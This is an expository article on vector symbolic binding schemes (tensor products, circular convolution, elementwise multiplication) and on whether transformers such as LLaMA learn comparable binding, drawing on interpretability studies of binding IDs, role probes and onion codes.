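# Whether Binding Learned by Transformers Resembles Vector Symbolic Binding

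## The binding problem and the schemes engineered to solve it

Binding is the representation of which items belong together, as opposed to which items are present. To understand "a red square and a blue circle", a reader must know that the red goes with the square, as well as which colours and shapes are mentioned. Artificial neural networks hold information as vectors, which are lists of numbers, and it is not obvious how a list of numbers could represent which items belong together. From 1990 onwards, several researchers devised schemes in which a fixed mathematical operation combines the vector for one item with the vector for another. Most of these schemes are now called vector symbolic architectures (VSAs). Transformers, the networks behind current language models, were not designed with such an operation, yet they can keep track of which colour belongs to which shape, so they must have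 learned some way of binding during training. Whether it resembles the engineered schemes matters to anyone who tries to interpret a model's internal vectors, because different schemes would represent the same four features as different patterns.

### Why adding vectors is not enough

Suppose a network has one vector for each feature and represents a scene by adding up the vectors of whatever the scene contains. Storing several items in one vector by addition goes by the name of superposition. (Researchers who study the internals of trained networks often use the word more narrowly, for a network that stores more features than its vectors have dimensions.) The red square and the blue circle become

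red + square + blue + circle

and a blue square with a red circle becomes

blue + square + red + circle.

Addition ignores order, so the two scenes produce the same vector, and no later processing of that vector can tell them apart.

*Vector Symbolic Architectures Answer Jackendoff's Challenges for Cognitive Neuroscience*, the paper by Gayler that gave the family of schemes its name, uses this pair of objects as its example. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, trace the problem to Frank Rosenblatt's work of 1961 and use the name that the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg later gave it, the "superposition catastrophe". The problem also arises outside vision. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that a plain sum of vectors cannot distinguish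 4 − 7 from 7 − 4, or "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats". The two papers draw nearly opposite conclusions. Greff and colleagues blamed the poor generalisation of the networks of their day on an inability to bind flexibly. McCoy and colleagues note that networks now excel at arithmetic, logic and code, which depend on structure, and infer that the structure must be somewhere in the vectors.

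One simple remedy is to give every combination its own vector, so that "red square" is as basic an item as "red". Ten colours and ten shapes then need a hundred vectors instead of twenty, and a combination that is new to the network has no vector. Another is to set aside a separate block of numbers for each position in the structure, such as the first object or the second, and copy the features into the right block. This fails when there are more positions than blocks. Both remedies are hard to apply to language. Gayler counted roughly 130 elements and 160 relations between them in the linguist Ray Jackendoff's full analysis of the sound, grammar and meaning of "The little star's beside a big star". Most sentences are also new to the listener, who has to do the binding in the time it takes to hear them.

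### The tensor product

*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) gave the first general solution. It describes structures in terms of roles and fillers. A role is a position in a structure (subject, first, shape), and a filler is the item that occupies it. Binding pairs each filler with its role, and unbinding uses the role to recover the filler from the bound representation. For example, the string "aba" consists of three pairs: *a* in first position, *b* in second, and *a* in third.

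Smolensky also considers roles defined by neighbours, such as "preceded by *a* and followed by *a*", which suit the sound rules of English past tenses better than absolute positions do. However, with these roles the strings "aaa" and "aaaa" produce the same set of pairs. The mathematics doesn't determine which roles to use, so anyone who describes a network's vectors in terms of roles and fillers is making a claim about the roles as well as the binding.

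To bind a filler vector f to a role vector r, the scheme multiplies every number in f by every number in r and keeps all the products. The result, written f⊗r, is the tensor product (or outer product) of the two: a table whose entry in row i and column j is fᵢ times rⱼ. A whole structure is the sum of these tables,

T = f₁⊗r₁ + f₂⊗r₂ + … + fₖ⊗rₖ,

and this sum is a tensor product representation (TPR). Multiplication does the binding, and addition only collects the pairs.

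Unbinding requires a condition on the roles. They must be linearly independent, which means that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. For each role rᵢ there is then a dual vector uᵢ, whose dot product with rᵢ is 1 and whose dot product with every other role in the structure is 0. (The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries.) Multiplying the table T by uᵢ gives

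T uᵢ = f₁(r₁·uᵢ) + f₂(r₂·uᵢ) + … + fₖ(rₖ·uᵢ) = fᵢ,

because every bracket is 0 except the one for the role in question. The filler comes back exactly, whatever the other fillers are.

A small case shows the arithmetic. Let the shapes be the roles and the colours the fillers, with square = (1, 0), circle = (0.6, 0.8), red = (1, 2) and blue = (3, 1). The two roles are independent, though far from being at right angles. Red⊗square is the table with rows (1, 0) and (2, 0), and blue⊗circle has rows (1.8, 2.4) and (0.6, 0.8), so the scene is

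T = rows (2.8, 2.4) and (2.6, 0.8).

The swapped scene, a blue square and a red circle, gives rows (3.6, 0.8) and (2.2, 1.6), so the two scenes no longer collide. The dual of square is (1, −0.75), whose dot product with square, (1, 0), is 1 and with circle, (0.6, 0.8), is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. Taking the dot product of each row of T with this dual gives 2.8 − 1.8 = 1 and 2.6 − 0.6 = 2, which is red. The dual of circle, (0, 1.25), gives 3 and 1, which is blue.

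Finding the duals takes some computation and requires knowing every role in use. Smolensky therefore also analyses the shortcut of multiplying T by the role vector itself. If the roles are all at right angles, this returns the correct filler up to a scale factor. Otherwise the result also includes the other fillers, each weighted by the cosine of the angle between its role and the probed role, multiplied by the ratio of their lengths. Smolensky calls this weight the intrusion. In the example both roles have length 1 and the cosine is 0.6, so probing with square returns (2.8, 2.6), which is red plus 0.6 times blue. This vector has a cosine of 0.94 with red and 0.91 with blue, so a system that picked the closest known colour would still choose red, but by a small margin.

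A space of N dimensions holds at most N independent roles. Beyond that number, exact unbinding is impossible, but the errors grow gradually. For role vectors pointing in random directions, Smolensky shows that the expected intrusion of one role on another is proportional to 1/√N. By that formula, the intrusions add up to the size of the correct filler at about 13 bindings in 100 role dimensions, and at about 40 in 1,000. This count is pessimistic because intrusions with opposite signs partly cancel.

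The main drawback is size, because binding two vectors of 1,000 numbers each produces a table of a million. If the bound pair then serves as a filler in a larger structure, as a clause does inside a sentence, the next table has a billion entries. This growth led Gayler to call the implementations "thoroughly impractical", and the later schemes were designed to remove it.

### Schemes that keep the length fixed

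The later schemes combine two vectors of length n into a third vector of length n, which can itself be bound to other vectors. They rely on the fact that randomly chosen vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly at right angles to one another. *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel, 2020) reports that in 10,000 dimensions, two random directions almost certainly meet at between 85 and 95 degrees. The field is also called hyperdimensional computing because it relies on very long random vectors, and *Hyperdimensional Computing* (Kanerva, 2009) used that name for the whole family of schemes.

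The scheme in Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, binds by circular convolution. As in the tensor product, every number in one vector multiplies every number in the other, but the scheme then adds the products together in groups. For vectors of three numbers, the binding c of role r and filler f is

c₀ = r₀f₀ + r₁f₂ + r₂f₁
c₁ = r₀f₁ + r₁f₀ + r₂f₂
c₂ = r₀f₂ + r₁f₁ + r₂f₀.

All nine products are there, packed into three sums. To unbind, one keeps the first number of the role vector, reverses the order of the rest, and convolves the result with c. Working this through for the first entry gives

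f₀(r₀² + r₁² + r₂²) + six further terms,

where each further term contains a product of two different entries of r. Plate requires the entries to be random and independent, with mean zero and variance 1/n. The bracket is then close to 1, and the six further terms are as likely to be positive as negative.

In a vector of length n, however, their combined variance is about 1/n, the same as that of the filler's own entries, so the retrieved vector is equal parts filler and noise. Its cosine with the true filler is about 0.71, and longer vectors do not improve it. Hiratani and Sompolinsky (2022) report an equivalent result in *Optimal quadratic binding for relational reasoning in vector symbolic neural architectures*, where the mean squared error of unbinding is half the variance of the filler, even when the vector holds a single pair. Each additional pair adds about as much noise again, so with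 k pairs the cosine falls to roughly 1/√(k + 1), or 0.5 for three pairs.

Longer vectors do improve the contrast with wrong answers. An unrelated random vector of 512 numbers typically has a cosine of about 0.04 with the result, positive or negative, so a cosine of 0.5 stands out clearly. Plate's scheme therefore needs a cleanup memory, which stores all the vectors the system knows and replaces the noisy result with its nearest match. The bound vector holds enough information to pick a filler from a list, but far too little to rebuild the filler without one. Plate estimates that three pairs drawn from 1,024 known items contain just under 60 bits of information, which 512 numbers can comfortably hold. The paper's capacity formula also gives a required length below 512, at about 365 numbers for three pairs, 1,024 candidates and a one per cent chance of any mistake.

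Plate's simulation encoded sentences in vectors of 512 numbers and deliberately used similar vectors for different people. Probing "Mark ate the fish" for its agent gave a result whose dot product was 0.62 with Mark, 0.47 with John and 0.41 with Paul. Probing "John ate" for its missing object gave no dot product above 0.07, so low values can indicate an empty role. The margin was much smaller for a nested sentence, "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish", where a single probe for the eater in the inner clause gave 0.27 for Mark and 0.23 for Paul. Retrieving the inner clause and cleaning it up before probing it is slower but more reliable.

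Circular convolution has an exact inverse for most vectors, but unbinding uses an approximate one because the exact inverse is usually a longer vector and amplifies the noise from the other pairs. The two inverses are the same for vectors whose Fourier transforms contain only complex numbers of length 1. The Fourier transform turns convolution into entry-by-entry multiplication, so binding these vectors adds the angles of the complex numbers, and unbinding subtracts them without error.

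Elementwise multiplication is simpler still. Gayler (1998), in *Multiplicative Binding, Representation Operators & Analogy*, introduced it as a binding operator. It multiplies the first entries of two vectors together, then the second entries, and so on. If all the entries are +1 or −1, every vector is its own inverse. For example, if square = (1, −1, 1, −1) and red = (1, 1, −1, 1), their product is (1, −1, −1, −1), and multiplying that by square again gives (1, 1, −1, 1), which is red. The product has the same length as the original vectors, and a vector bound in a single pair can be recovered without noise. Recovery is no longer exact if the entries are drawn from a continuous range, because their squares are not all 1.

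A cleanup memory is still necessary with a noiseless inverse. When the vector holds a sum of k pairs, multiplying it by one role recovers that role's filler but turns each of the other pairs into a new random vector, so the result has a cosine of about 1/√k with the correct filler. Exact inversion removes about one pair's worth of noise compared with convolution, which is a large improvement with one or two pairs but negligible with fifteen.

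*Fully Distributed Representation* describes Kanerva's binary spatter code, which encodes a conventional record with separate fields as one long random string of bits with no fields, and extracts the fields again on demand. The code binds by exclusive or (XOR), which outputs 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. XOR is its own inverse and preserves length. It is equivalent to Gayler's multiplication, with 0 written as +1 and 1 as −1. The two schemes differ in how they superpose bound pairs. The binary spatter code takes a majority vote at each position to keep the result binary, which discards information. With three pairs in the vector, an unbound filler agrees with the original in about three quarters of its bits, compared with half for an unrelated vector, so a cleanup memory is again needed to recover the original.

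All three operations give the same result whichever vector comes first. When order matters, a permutation, which shuffles a vector's entries in a fixed way, can mark each vector's position. A permutation preserves the vector's length, can be reversed exactly, and turns a random vector into one almost unrelated to it. Schlegel and colleagues use permutations to encode three-letter sequences. For "the", they leave the vector for *t* unchanged, shift the entries of the vector for *h* by one place and those of the vector for *e* by two, and bind the results. Without the shifts, "the" and "het" would have the same code.

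Gayler found another use for it, in a problem that binding alone does not solve. If a scene contains a little star and a red star, and each adjective is bound to its noun, the sum is

little∗star + red∗star = (little + red)∗star,

which could equally describe one star that is both little and red. What the code lacks is a vector that stands for each individual object, to which all of that object's features can attach. Gayler computes one by permuting the description of the object and binding the permuted version to the original.

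Schlegel and colleagues measured how long the vectors have to be in practice. They drew random vectors from a memory of 1,000, stored pairs of them in one superposition, and looked for the shortest length at which unbinding and cleanup recovered 99 per cent of the vectors. The last column gives their results for 15 pairs.

| Scheme | Unbinding | Length of result | Noise with a single pair | Length needed for 15 pairs |
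|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor product | Multiply by the dual vector | n² | None | – |
| Circular convolution | Convolve with the reordered role | n | As large as the filler | 520 |
| Angle addition | Subtract angles | n | None | 340 |
| Multiplication of ±1, sums left as whole numbers | Multiply again | n | None | 490 |
| Multiplication of ±1, sums cut back to ±1 | Multiply again | n | None | 780 |
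| XOR with majority vote | XOR again | n | None | 750 |

The two rows for multiplication differ only in how the sum is treated, and this difference changes the required length far more than the choice between convolution and multiplication does. Storing 15 single vectors took nearly the same lengths as storing 15 pairs (510 for convolution, for example), so most of the interference comes from superposition and very little from binding. Vectors of the same length can need different amounts of memory, because an angle takes more storage than a bit.

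### One family of operations

These schemes look like separate inventions, but they are close relatives. The tensor product keeps the full table of products between filler and role. Elementwise multiplication, as Schlegel and colleagues observe, keeps the diagonal of that table and discards the rest, and circular convolution adds up the table along its diagonals, wrapping round at the edges. Hiratani and Sompolinsky put them all into one formula,

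cₖ = Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼₖ fᵢ rⱼ,

in which the array P of fixed coefficients is the only thing that varies. A scheme of this form takes the tensor product and passes it through a linear map, usually one that makes it smaller. The majority vote in the binary code is an additional, nonlinear step, and a few of the schemes that Schlegel and colleagues survey do not fit at all, among them one that shifts one vector by an amount computed from the other. The major ones do fit. They are compressed or restricted tensor products, and the noise in unbinding is the price of the compression.

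Hiratani and Sompolinsky searched numerically for the best P with output of length n. For a single pair, they found one with an error of 1/5, against 1/2 for convolution. It is based on the octonions, an eight-dimensional relative of the complex numbers. When the vector holds many pairs, this advantage disappears, and a P filled with random numbers does as well as any of the designed ones. If this carries over to trained networks, we would have little reason to expect a network that had to pack many pairs into one vector to learn convolution in particular.

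The same paper warns that addition is not enough for binding, even though it can be undone. With a single pair, c = a + b, subtracting b returns a exactly. With two pairs, subtracting b₁ leaves a₁ + a₂ + b₂, and nothing in that sum marks a₁ as the partner of b₁. A binding operation must therefore also keep pairs distinct when they are stored in the same vector.

### The parts of a transformer

The engineered schemes assume that a whole structure must fit into one vector. A transformer instead splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a separate vector for each one, called the token's residual stream. Every layer reads the stream and adds to it, so it works as a communication channel between layers. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) takes this description from earlier research. "Square" and "circle" have separate streams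 from the start, and the model can write "red" into one and "blue" into the other, but it still has to get each colour to the right stream.

Attention moves information between tokens. Learned matrices compute a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score for how relevant the second token is to the first. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, which are used to compute a weighted sum of the values. Another learned matrix transforms this sum, and the layer adds the result to the first token's residual stream. In a model that generates text from left to right, a token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens. Each layer runs several of these units, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. One can read the lookup as a form of unbinding in which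 the query acts as the role.

A head that copies "red" into the stream at "square" multiplies the vector for red by the head's own matrices before adding it. Wattenberg and Viégas compare this to a known way of storing an ordered pair, r = Ax + By, in which two different matrices keep the first and second items distinct in the sum. They say the likeness is inexact because a single head's matrices pass on only part of a vector, and different heads may not write in clearly separate directions.

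The other component of a layer is the feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a learned matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the output to the residual stream. The nonlinear step lets it respond to a combination of features, such as red and square together, in a way that no sum of separate responses to red and to square could match.

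These vectors may contain a pattern that the model doesn't use. To test whether the model uses it, researchers perform a causal intervention, in which they edit an internal vector and check whether the model's output changes as their hypothesis predicts. For example, McCoy and colleagues took a network's representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" and moved "clever" from the role of the subject's adjective to that of the object's adjective. The network then behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

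## Tests for calling a learned scheme the same kind of binding

If editing a network's vectors makes it treat the lawyer as the clever one, the network must bind "clever" to a noun somehow, but not necessarily the way a VSA does. The claim that a model does VSA binding can be about its behaviour, geometry or operation, and each needs different evidence.

### Behaviour, geometry and operation

The behavioural claim is only that the model's answers require binding. If scenes differ only in which colour goes with which shape, a model that correctly reports the colour of the square must hold that information somewhere. Many mechanisms could do this. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues, 2021) describes one from neuroscience in which neurons firing in synchrony mark their features as belonging together, without a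 bound vector.

The geometric claim is that the vectors match a linearly transformed tensor product representation (TPR), meaning a TPR flattened into a single vector, multiplied by a learned matrix W and shifted by a learned offset. McCoy and colleagues make this kind of claim, but explicitly say they are not claiming that networks compute tensor products. They compare themselves to a biologist who describes a complete feather without studying how feathers grow.

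This geometry makes predictions that can fail. If the roles are positions in a list, the vector for QMZ, minus the vector for QS, plus the vector for VS, must equal the vector for VMZ, because everything else cancels. But the equation holds for any code that adds up one vector per pair, even if those vectors have nothing in common. A sharper test looks inside the pairs. Let v(red, square) be what that pair contributes to the total, and compute

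v(red, square) − v(blue, square) − v(red, circle) + v(blue, circle).

One test uses v(colour, shape), the vector a transformer forms for an object of that colour and shape, to compute v(red, square) − v(red, circle) − v(blue, square) + v(blue, circle). The result is zero if v is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, and (red − blue)⊗(square − circle) if v is their tensor product. A non-zero result therefore rules out addition, but establishing multiplication requires a consistent pattern over many colours and shapes.

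The operational claim is that some layer performs binding or unbinding. *Attention as Binding* (2025) interprets attention as a soft, approximate version of VSA algebra in which queries and keys act as roles, values are the fillers, and the attention weights do the unbinding. The operational claim could be true without the geometric one, since a head could match a query to a key and retrieve a colour even if no single vector ever contained a bound pair. Conversely, a network could produce tensor-product geometry just by copying vectors into the right places.

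### What a VSA-like scheme should do

The most important criterion is that one rule binds all pairs of roles and fillers, including new ones. In the engineered schemes, this follows from the algebra. *Vector Symbolic Architectures as a Computing Framework for Emerging Hardware* (2021) lists distributivity over addition as a property of multiplication, so c⊙(a + b) = c⊙a + c⊙b, where ⊙ is elementwise multiplication. If two fillers share a component a, they therefore share the component c⊙a after both are bound to the role c.

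Reading a role out of a network's vectors doesn't show that the network uses such a rule. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes, which classify a vector by a weighted sum of its entries, to tell whether a noun was the one acting or the one acted upon. At the last token of the sentence, the probes were right 97.5 to 98.9 per cent of the time in three language models when tested on pairs of nouns they had seen in training. On a pair they had not seen, accuracy fell to about 28 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers attribute this below-chance result to their probing setup, so it isn't evidence that the models store each pair separately. But the high score on familiar pairs doesn't show that the models use a common rule either.

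The scheme should also be invertible, meaning that a fixed operation recovers the filler when given the role. Requiring exact recovery would be unreasonable, since Plate's convolution doesn't achieve it and Schlegel and colleagues list no unbinding operation for one of their eleven schemes. It seems enough that the result identifies the right filler among the known ones.

Finding the role when the filler is unknown is harder. For a single pair T = f⊗r, the role can be found from

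TᵀT = |f|² (r⊗r),

which multiplies entries of T by one another, and no linear probe can do that. Dawlah and colleagues therefore also tried a quadratic probe. A linear probe that fails on new fillers is thus weak evidence against multiplicative binding.

These properties must survive when one vector holds several pairs, since a single pair presents no risk of confusion.

In most of the fixed-length schemes, a bound vector is also nearly at right angles to both of its parts, but it can still resemble other bound vectors. As Kleyko and colleagues explain, the similarity of two bound pairs is the product of the similarities of their parts. In the worked example of the tensor product, red and blue have a cosine of 0.71, and square and circle 0.6, so red⊗square and blue⊗circle have a cosine of 0.42. If the code instead kept colour and shape in separate blocks, all scaled to the same length, the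 cosine would be the average, 0.65. Comparing cosines is therefore a useful test for an engineered code, but it is unreliable for a trained network, whose matrix W can stretch the space and change every cosine.

A bound result should be able to serve as a filler in a larger structure. Keeping the length fixed makes this easy, but Kleyko and colleagues regard fixed length as a mathematical convenience, not a requirement. On their account, whether the tensor product counts as a VSA depends on whether one requires fixed length. A learned scheme should not be disqualified because its bound results vary in length or resemble their parts.

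Finally, the model has to use the bound vector, which is difficult to demonstrate. Dawlah and colleagues edited the residual stream along a direction fitted to a noun's role. In one model, pushing towards "agent" raised the log-odds of naming that noun as the agent by 0.94, pushing the other way lowered them by 0.99, and an equally large push in a random direction did almost nothing. The edit seems to have biased the answer without changing the model's representation of who did what to whom. A push that altered the binding should have had different effects depending on the noun's actual role in the sentence, but any such difference was no larger than when they pushed along the direction for a noun that wasn't in the sentence. The edit may also have been too weak to reach the binding, because a separate check of the editing method failed in all three models.

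### Why summed tags lose the pairing

Additive codes fail the requirement to hold several pairs, and the proof takes one line:

(red + square) + (blue + circle) = (red + circle) + (blue + square).

The two scenes become one vector, as with any plain sum of features, even if the parts first go through learned transformations. If each pair of filler f and role r contributes g(f) + h(r), for any functions g and h, the total is the sum of all the g's plus the sum of all the h's, whichever filler goes with whichever role. This covers the formula Ax + By from Wattenberg and Viégas, where x is a colour and y a shape. Once two such pairs are summed, the total doesn't determine which colour went with which shape. Using a different matrix for each shape would preserve the pairing. The scene would then be M₁red + M₂blue, with M₁ standing for square and M₂ for circle. Kleyko and colleagues class this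 as multiplicative binding because the role multiplies the filler.

Tags fail for the same reason. Suppose a model marks red and square with a tag t₁, and blue and circle with t₂. The sum of the four tagged vectors is

red + square + blue + circle + 2t₁ + 2t₂,

which is again the same for both scenes.

A transformer can avoid the loss by not summing. If red + t₁ sits in one token's residual stream and square + t₁ in another's, the model can compare the two streams and detect the shared tag. Additive tags are therefore adequate while the items stay in separate tokens, but not if an attention head averages the four streams into one, for instance to summarise the scene at a full stop.

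The other escape is to apply a nonlinear function to each pair before summing. Squaring is the simplest case. Entry by entry,

(f + r)² = f² + r² + 2fr,

and the last term is elementwise multiplication, the binding operator that Gayler introduced. The squares of the separate parts still add up to the same total in both scenes, but the products do not. With red = (1, 2), blue = (3, 1), square = (1, 0) and circle = (0.6, 0.8), as before, the plain sum is (5.6, 3.8) for either scene. If each pair is squared first, the red square and blue circle give (16.96, 7.24), and the blue square and red circle give (18.56, 8.84).

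Transformers rarely square anything directly, but their feed-forward networks contain functions with a similar effect. A common one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For entries of +1 and −1,

ReLU(f + r) = (1 + f + r + fr)/2,

which again includes the product. So the discovery that a model adds a tag or a role vector to a filler at one layer doesn't settle what kind of binding it uses. A feed-forward network may turn the sum into a product before attention combines it with other pairs. The order matters, because a nonlinearity applied after the pairs have been summed comes too late.

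### Slots, lookup tables and onions

Some codes meet part of the description, and they show which criteria do the real work.

| Code | One rule for all pairs | Recovering a filler when several pairs share a vector | Result unlike its parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular convolution | Yes | Approximate, with cleanup | Yes |
| Sum of filler and role | Yes | Impossible | No |
| Concatenated slots | Yes | Exact, up to the number of slots | No |
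| One stored vector per pair | No | By searching the stored pairs | Yes, if the vectors are random |
| Onion code | Yes | Only in sequence | No |

Even a simple scheme like concatenated slots, where each position has its own block of numbers, is exactly a tensor product. The roles are one-hot vectors, with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so the first slot's role is (1, 0) and the second's is (0, 1). Then red⊗(1, 0) + blue⊗(0, 1) is a table with red in its first column and blue in its second, and laying the columns end to end gives the two slots.

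If a learned matrix rotates a vector made of separate slots, the slots are no longer visible in the individual numbers, but nothing else changes. A tensor product with a few orthogonal roles is therefore a set of slots in different coordinates. Finding one in a network supports the geometric claim, but the network may only have copied fillers into slots.

A lookup table stores an unrelated vector for each colour-shape pair and represents a scene as the sum of its pairs' vectors. This keeps scenes distinct, and a model could use it. It also fits the formula for a linearly-transformed TPR. If every colour and every shape has a one-hot vector, the tensor product of a colour and a shape is a table with a single 1, and W returns the vector stored for that entry. The formula excludes a lookup table only if the filler and role vectors are too short to give every pair an independent entry.

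McCoy and colleagues tested their method on an artificial encoder that assigned a random vector to each pair. The method fitted the encoder well on the pairs used for fitting but failed completely on the others. A good fit can therefore occur without systematic binding, which is why tests on held-out pairs are so important.

The onion code is the most awkward case. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent networks to repeat random sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. These networks read one token at a time and keep a single running vector. The researchers first looked for slots in rotated coordinates by swapping the contents of candidate subspaces between sequences. The swaps changed the output as predicted every time in networks with vectors of 1,024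 numbers, but never in networks with 48 or 64. Yet these smaller networks repeated 95 and 97 per cent of the sequences correctly, respectively.

They had learned to mark position by magnitude. The proof that sums lose the pairing assumes that every pair enters at the same strength, and these networks avoid it by giving each position its own strength. Suppose *a* = (1, 0), *b* = (0, 1), and the three positions have strengths 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence "bab" becomes

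b + 0.1a + 0.01b = (0.1, 1.01).

The closest known symbol is *b*. Subtracting it leaves (0.1, 0.01), which is closest in direction to *a*. Subtracting 0.1*a* then leaves (0, 0.01), which points in the direction of *b* again. The name comes from the way the decoder peels off one layer at a time.

No linear operation could read the second position directly, because removing the first token would mean discarding every direction a first token can take, and the second token uses the same directions. Consistent with this, in experiments, probes that read the whole sequence at once failed on the networks with 64 numbers, while a probe that removed the symbols in order was 98 per cent accurate.

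The networks also use this code. Csordás and colleagues replaced a symbol by adding the difference between the new symbol's vector and the old one's, scaled for its position. This produced the intended sequence 83 per cent of the time with 48 numbers and 87 per cent with 64. Fixing the parameters that control how the scale changes with position reduced the success rate to 21 per cent.

The onion code seems to have the role–filler geometry of VSA binding but not its algebra. The edit multiplies a symbol's vector, entry by entry, by a vector of scales for the position, so in form it is a role–filler product with one rule for all symbols. Csordás and colleagues call the representation non-linear, but their formula for rebuilding the vector is a weighted sum, and the nonlinearity lies in the decoding. A fitted TPR could describe such a code very well even though unbinding a chosen position, the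 operation that makes a TPR useful, would not work.

The same edit also worked 94 per cent of the time in the networks with 1,024 numbers, which do have a separate subspace for each position. A successful causal edit therefore doesn't rule out other hypotheses. Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers. They suspect that onion codes could arise there too, but these codes suit reading a list in order or in reverse and cannot support retrieval in an arbitrary order.

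## Additive tags that link an entity to its attribute

After reading that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, a language model should answer Paris for Alice and Bangkok for Bob, whichever question comes first. *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) concludes that models do this by adding one pair of matching vectors to "Alice" and "France" and a different pair to "Bob" and "Thailand". These vectors are binding tags, which the paper calls binding IDs. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose tag matches Bob's.

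### Swapping vectors between contexts

The main experiments used LLaMA-30b, a language model from Meta. Feng and Steinhardt ran it on a short text about two people, saved the residual stream of every token at every layer, replaced one token's vectors with others, and then asked the model a question. They kept the text's other vectors fixed so that an edit at "France" could not affect "Bob" later in the text. The method therefore tests how the vectors store the pairing, but not how the model computed them.

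They hypothesize that the vectors at a name (the entity) affect the answer only through which name it is and which pair it belongs to. They write this as Γ_E(e, k), where k numbers the pairs from 0, and use Γ_A(a, k) for the countries (the attributes).

If this is right, vectors from one text should work in another, a property the paper calls factorizability. Suppose a second text begins with Carol, who lives in the capital of Italy, and its vectors at "Italy" replace those at "France" in the first text. Both countries belong to pair 0, so the model should now answer "Rome" when asked about Alice, and its answer about Bob should stay the same. The model's probabilities shifted as predicted. When the researchers replaced the vectors for both the name and the country of a pair, the model answered correctly for the new name and gave all the candidate answers roughly equal probability for the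 old one.

The vectors should also work regardless of their position in the text. LLaMA encodes a token's position by rotating its queries and keys at each layer, so Feng and Steinhardt could change a token's apparent position without altering its residual stream. Moving the two names past each other made almost no difference. Moving the countries had a small effect, because whichever country appeared later became a more likely answer to both questions. They treat this as a bias towards recent text and correct for it by comparing each answer's log-probability with its median across questions.

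Neither result shows that the tag is additive. If the model multiplied each name by a matrix that depended on k, the resulting vectors would also work in other texts and in any position.

### Adding and subtracting a tag

The additive hypothesis splits each vector into a part for the item and a part for the pair:

Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)
Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k).

Nobody can observe the tags b directly, but their differences are easy to estimate. Feng and Steinhardt took the vector at the second country minus the vector at the first and averaged this over 500 samples. The countries vary at random, so their own contributions cancel and leave

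Δ_A = b_A(1) − b_A(0).

Adding Δ_A to the first country's vector and subtracting it from the second's should exchange their tags. France would then have the tag that matches Bob's, so the model should answer Paris for Bob. Exchanging the names' tags with a similar difference, Δ_E, should have the same effect. Making both exchanges should restore the original answers. The table gives the percentage of answers that agreed with the original text, first for these edits and then for random vectors of the same length.

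| Tags exchanged | First name | Second name | First name, random vectors | Second name, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100 | – | – |
| Countries (attributes) | 0 | 3 | 98 | 100 |
| Names (entities) | 0 | 1 | 98 | 100 |
| Both | 97 | 99 | 97 | 100 |

The score compares only the two candidate answers, so 0 per cent means that the model always chose the other one. Choosing at random would have given a score of about 50 per cent. The recovery in the last row is the strongest evidence here, because if the edit had merely damaged the vectors, editing more of them would not have restored the score.

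The model also uses the edited pairing in further reasoning. In a harder task, LLaMA-65b had to infer Elizabeth's favourite colour from a text that gives only where she lives and a question that adds that the person living in Paris likes tan, the person living in Tokyo likes orange, and so on. It was right 73 to 79 per cent of the time without edits, 24 to 28 per cent after one exchange, and 71 to 77 per cent after both.

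### How general the tags are

In a VSA, any new random vector works well as a role, but the tags in LLaMA are more restricted. Feng and Steinhardt gave both pairs the same tag, which reduced accuracy to chance, and then added new tags made from weighted combinations of known tag differences. Accuracy recovered if the two new tags were far enough apart, even when the weights were negative, but stayed at chance if they were close together. The tags therefore seem to occupy a continuous subspace in which distance determines how well the model can distinguish two pairs, while a random direction in the full space has no effect.

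Tags from one task also work in another. The researchers replaced the tags in texts about three people and three capitals with tags estimated elsewhere. Accuracy was 88 per cent with tags from the same task and 87 per cent with tags from sentences that list all the names before all the countries. Tags from a task about food gave 80 per cent, and tags from coloured shapes gave 71 per cent. Tags from biographies gave only 47 per cent, perhaps because each attribute there is a whole sentence and a single token's vector captures little of it. Random vectors gave 31 per cent, close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing. In the LLaMA and Pythia families, tag exchanges worked better in larger models.

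Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, found the same additive pattern in newer Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-3 models. They used texts describing small structures, such as a family in which Alice has a daughter Beth, who has a daughter Carol. They subtracted a name's vector in one role from its vector in another to get a "role-swap vector". Adding this to one name's vector and subtracting it from another's made the model answer as if the two people had swapped places in the family.

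These tags appear to do more than mark two items as a pair. In another experiment, Qin and colleagues replaced the vectors at the first "Beth" with those at "Eve" from a parallel text about another family. The model then treated Eve as Alice's daughter, as expected, but also as Carol's mother, although the second clause still named Beth. The vectors at "Eve" must have carried something that stood for the middle person in the family, whom both clauses mention.

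Additive tags are not the only binding mechanism. Feng and Steinhardt found an exception in a multiple-choice task, where the model reads options such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", then a film review, and answers with a letter. They ran Tulu-13b, a version of LLaMA further trained on instructions, and copied in vectors from a text with the letters exchanged. Copying only the vectors at the end of each option, at the fragment "ative" and the space after it, switched almost all the answers. If additive tags did the binding, this should have changed nothing, because these tokens are the same in both texts and belong to the same pair.

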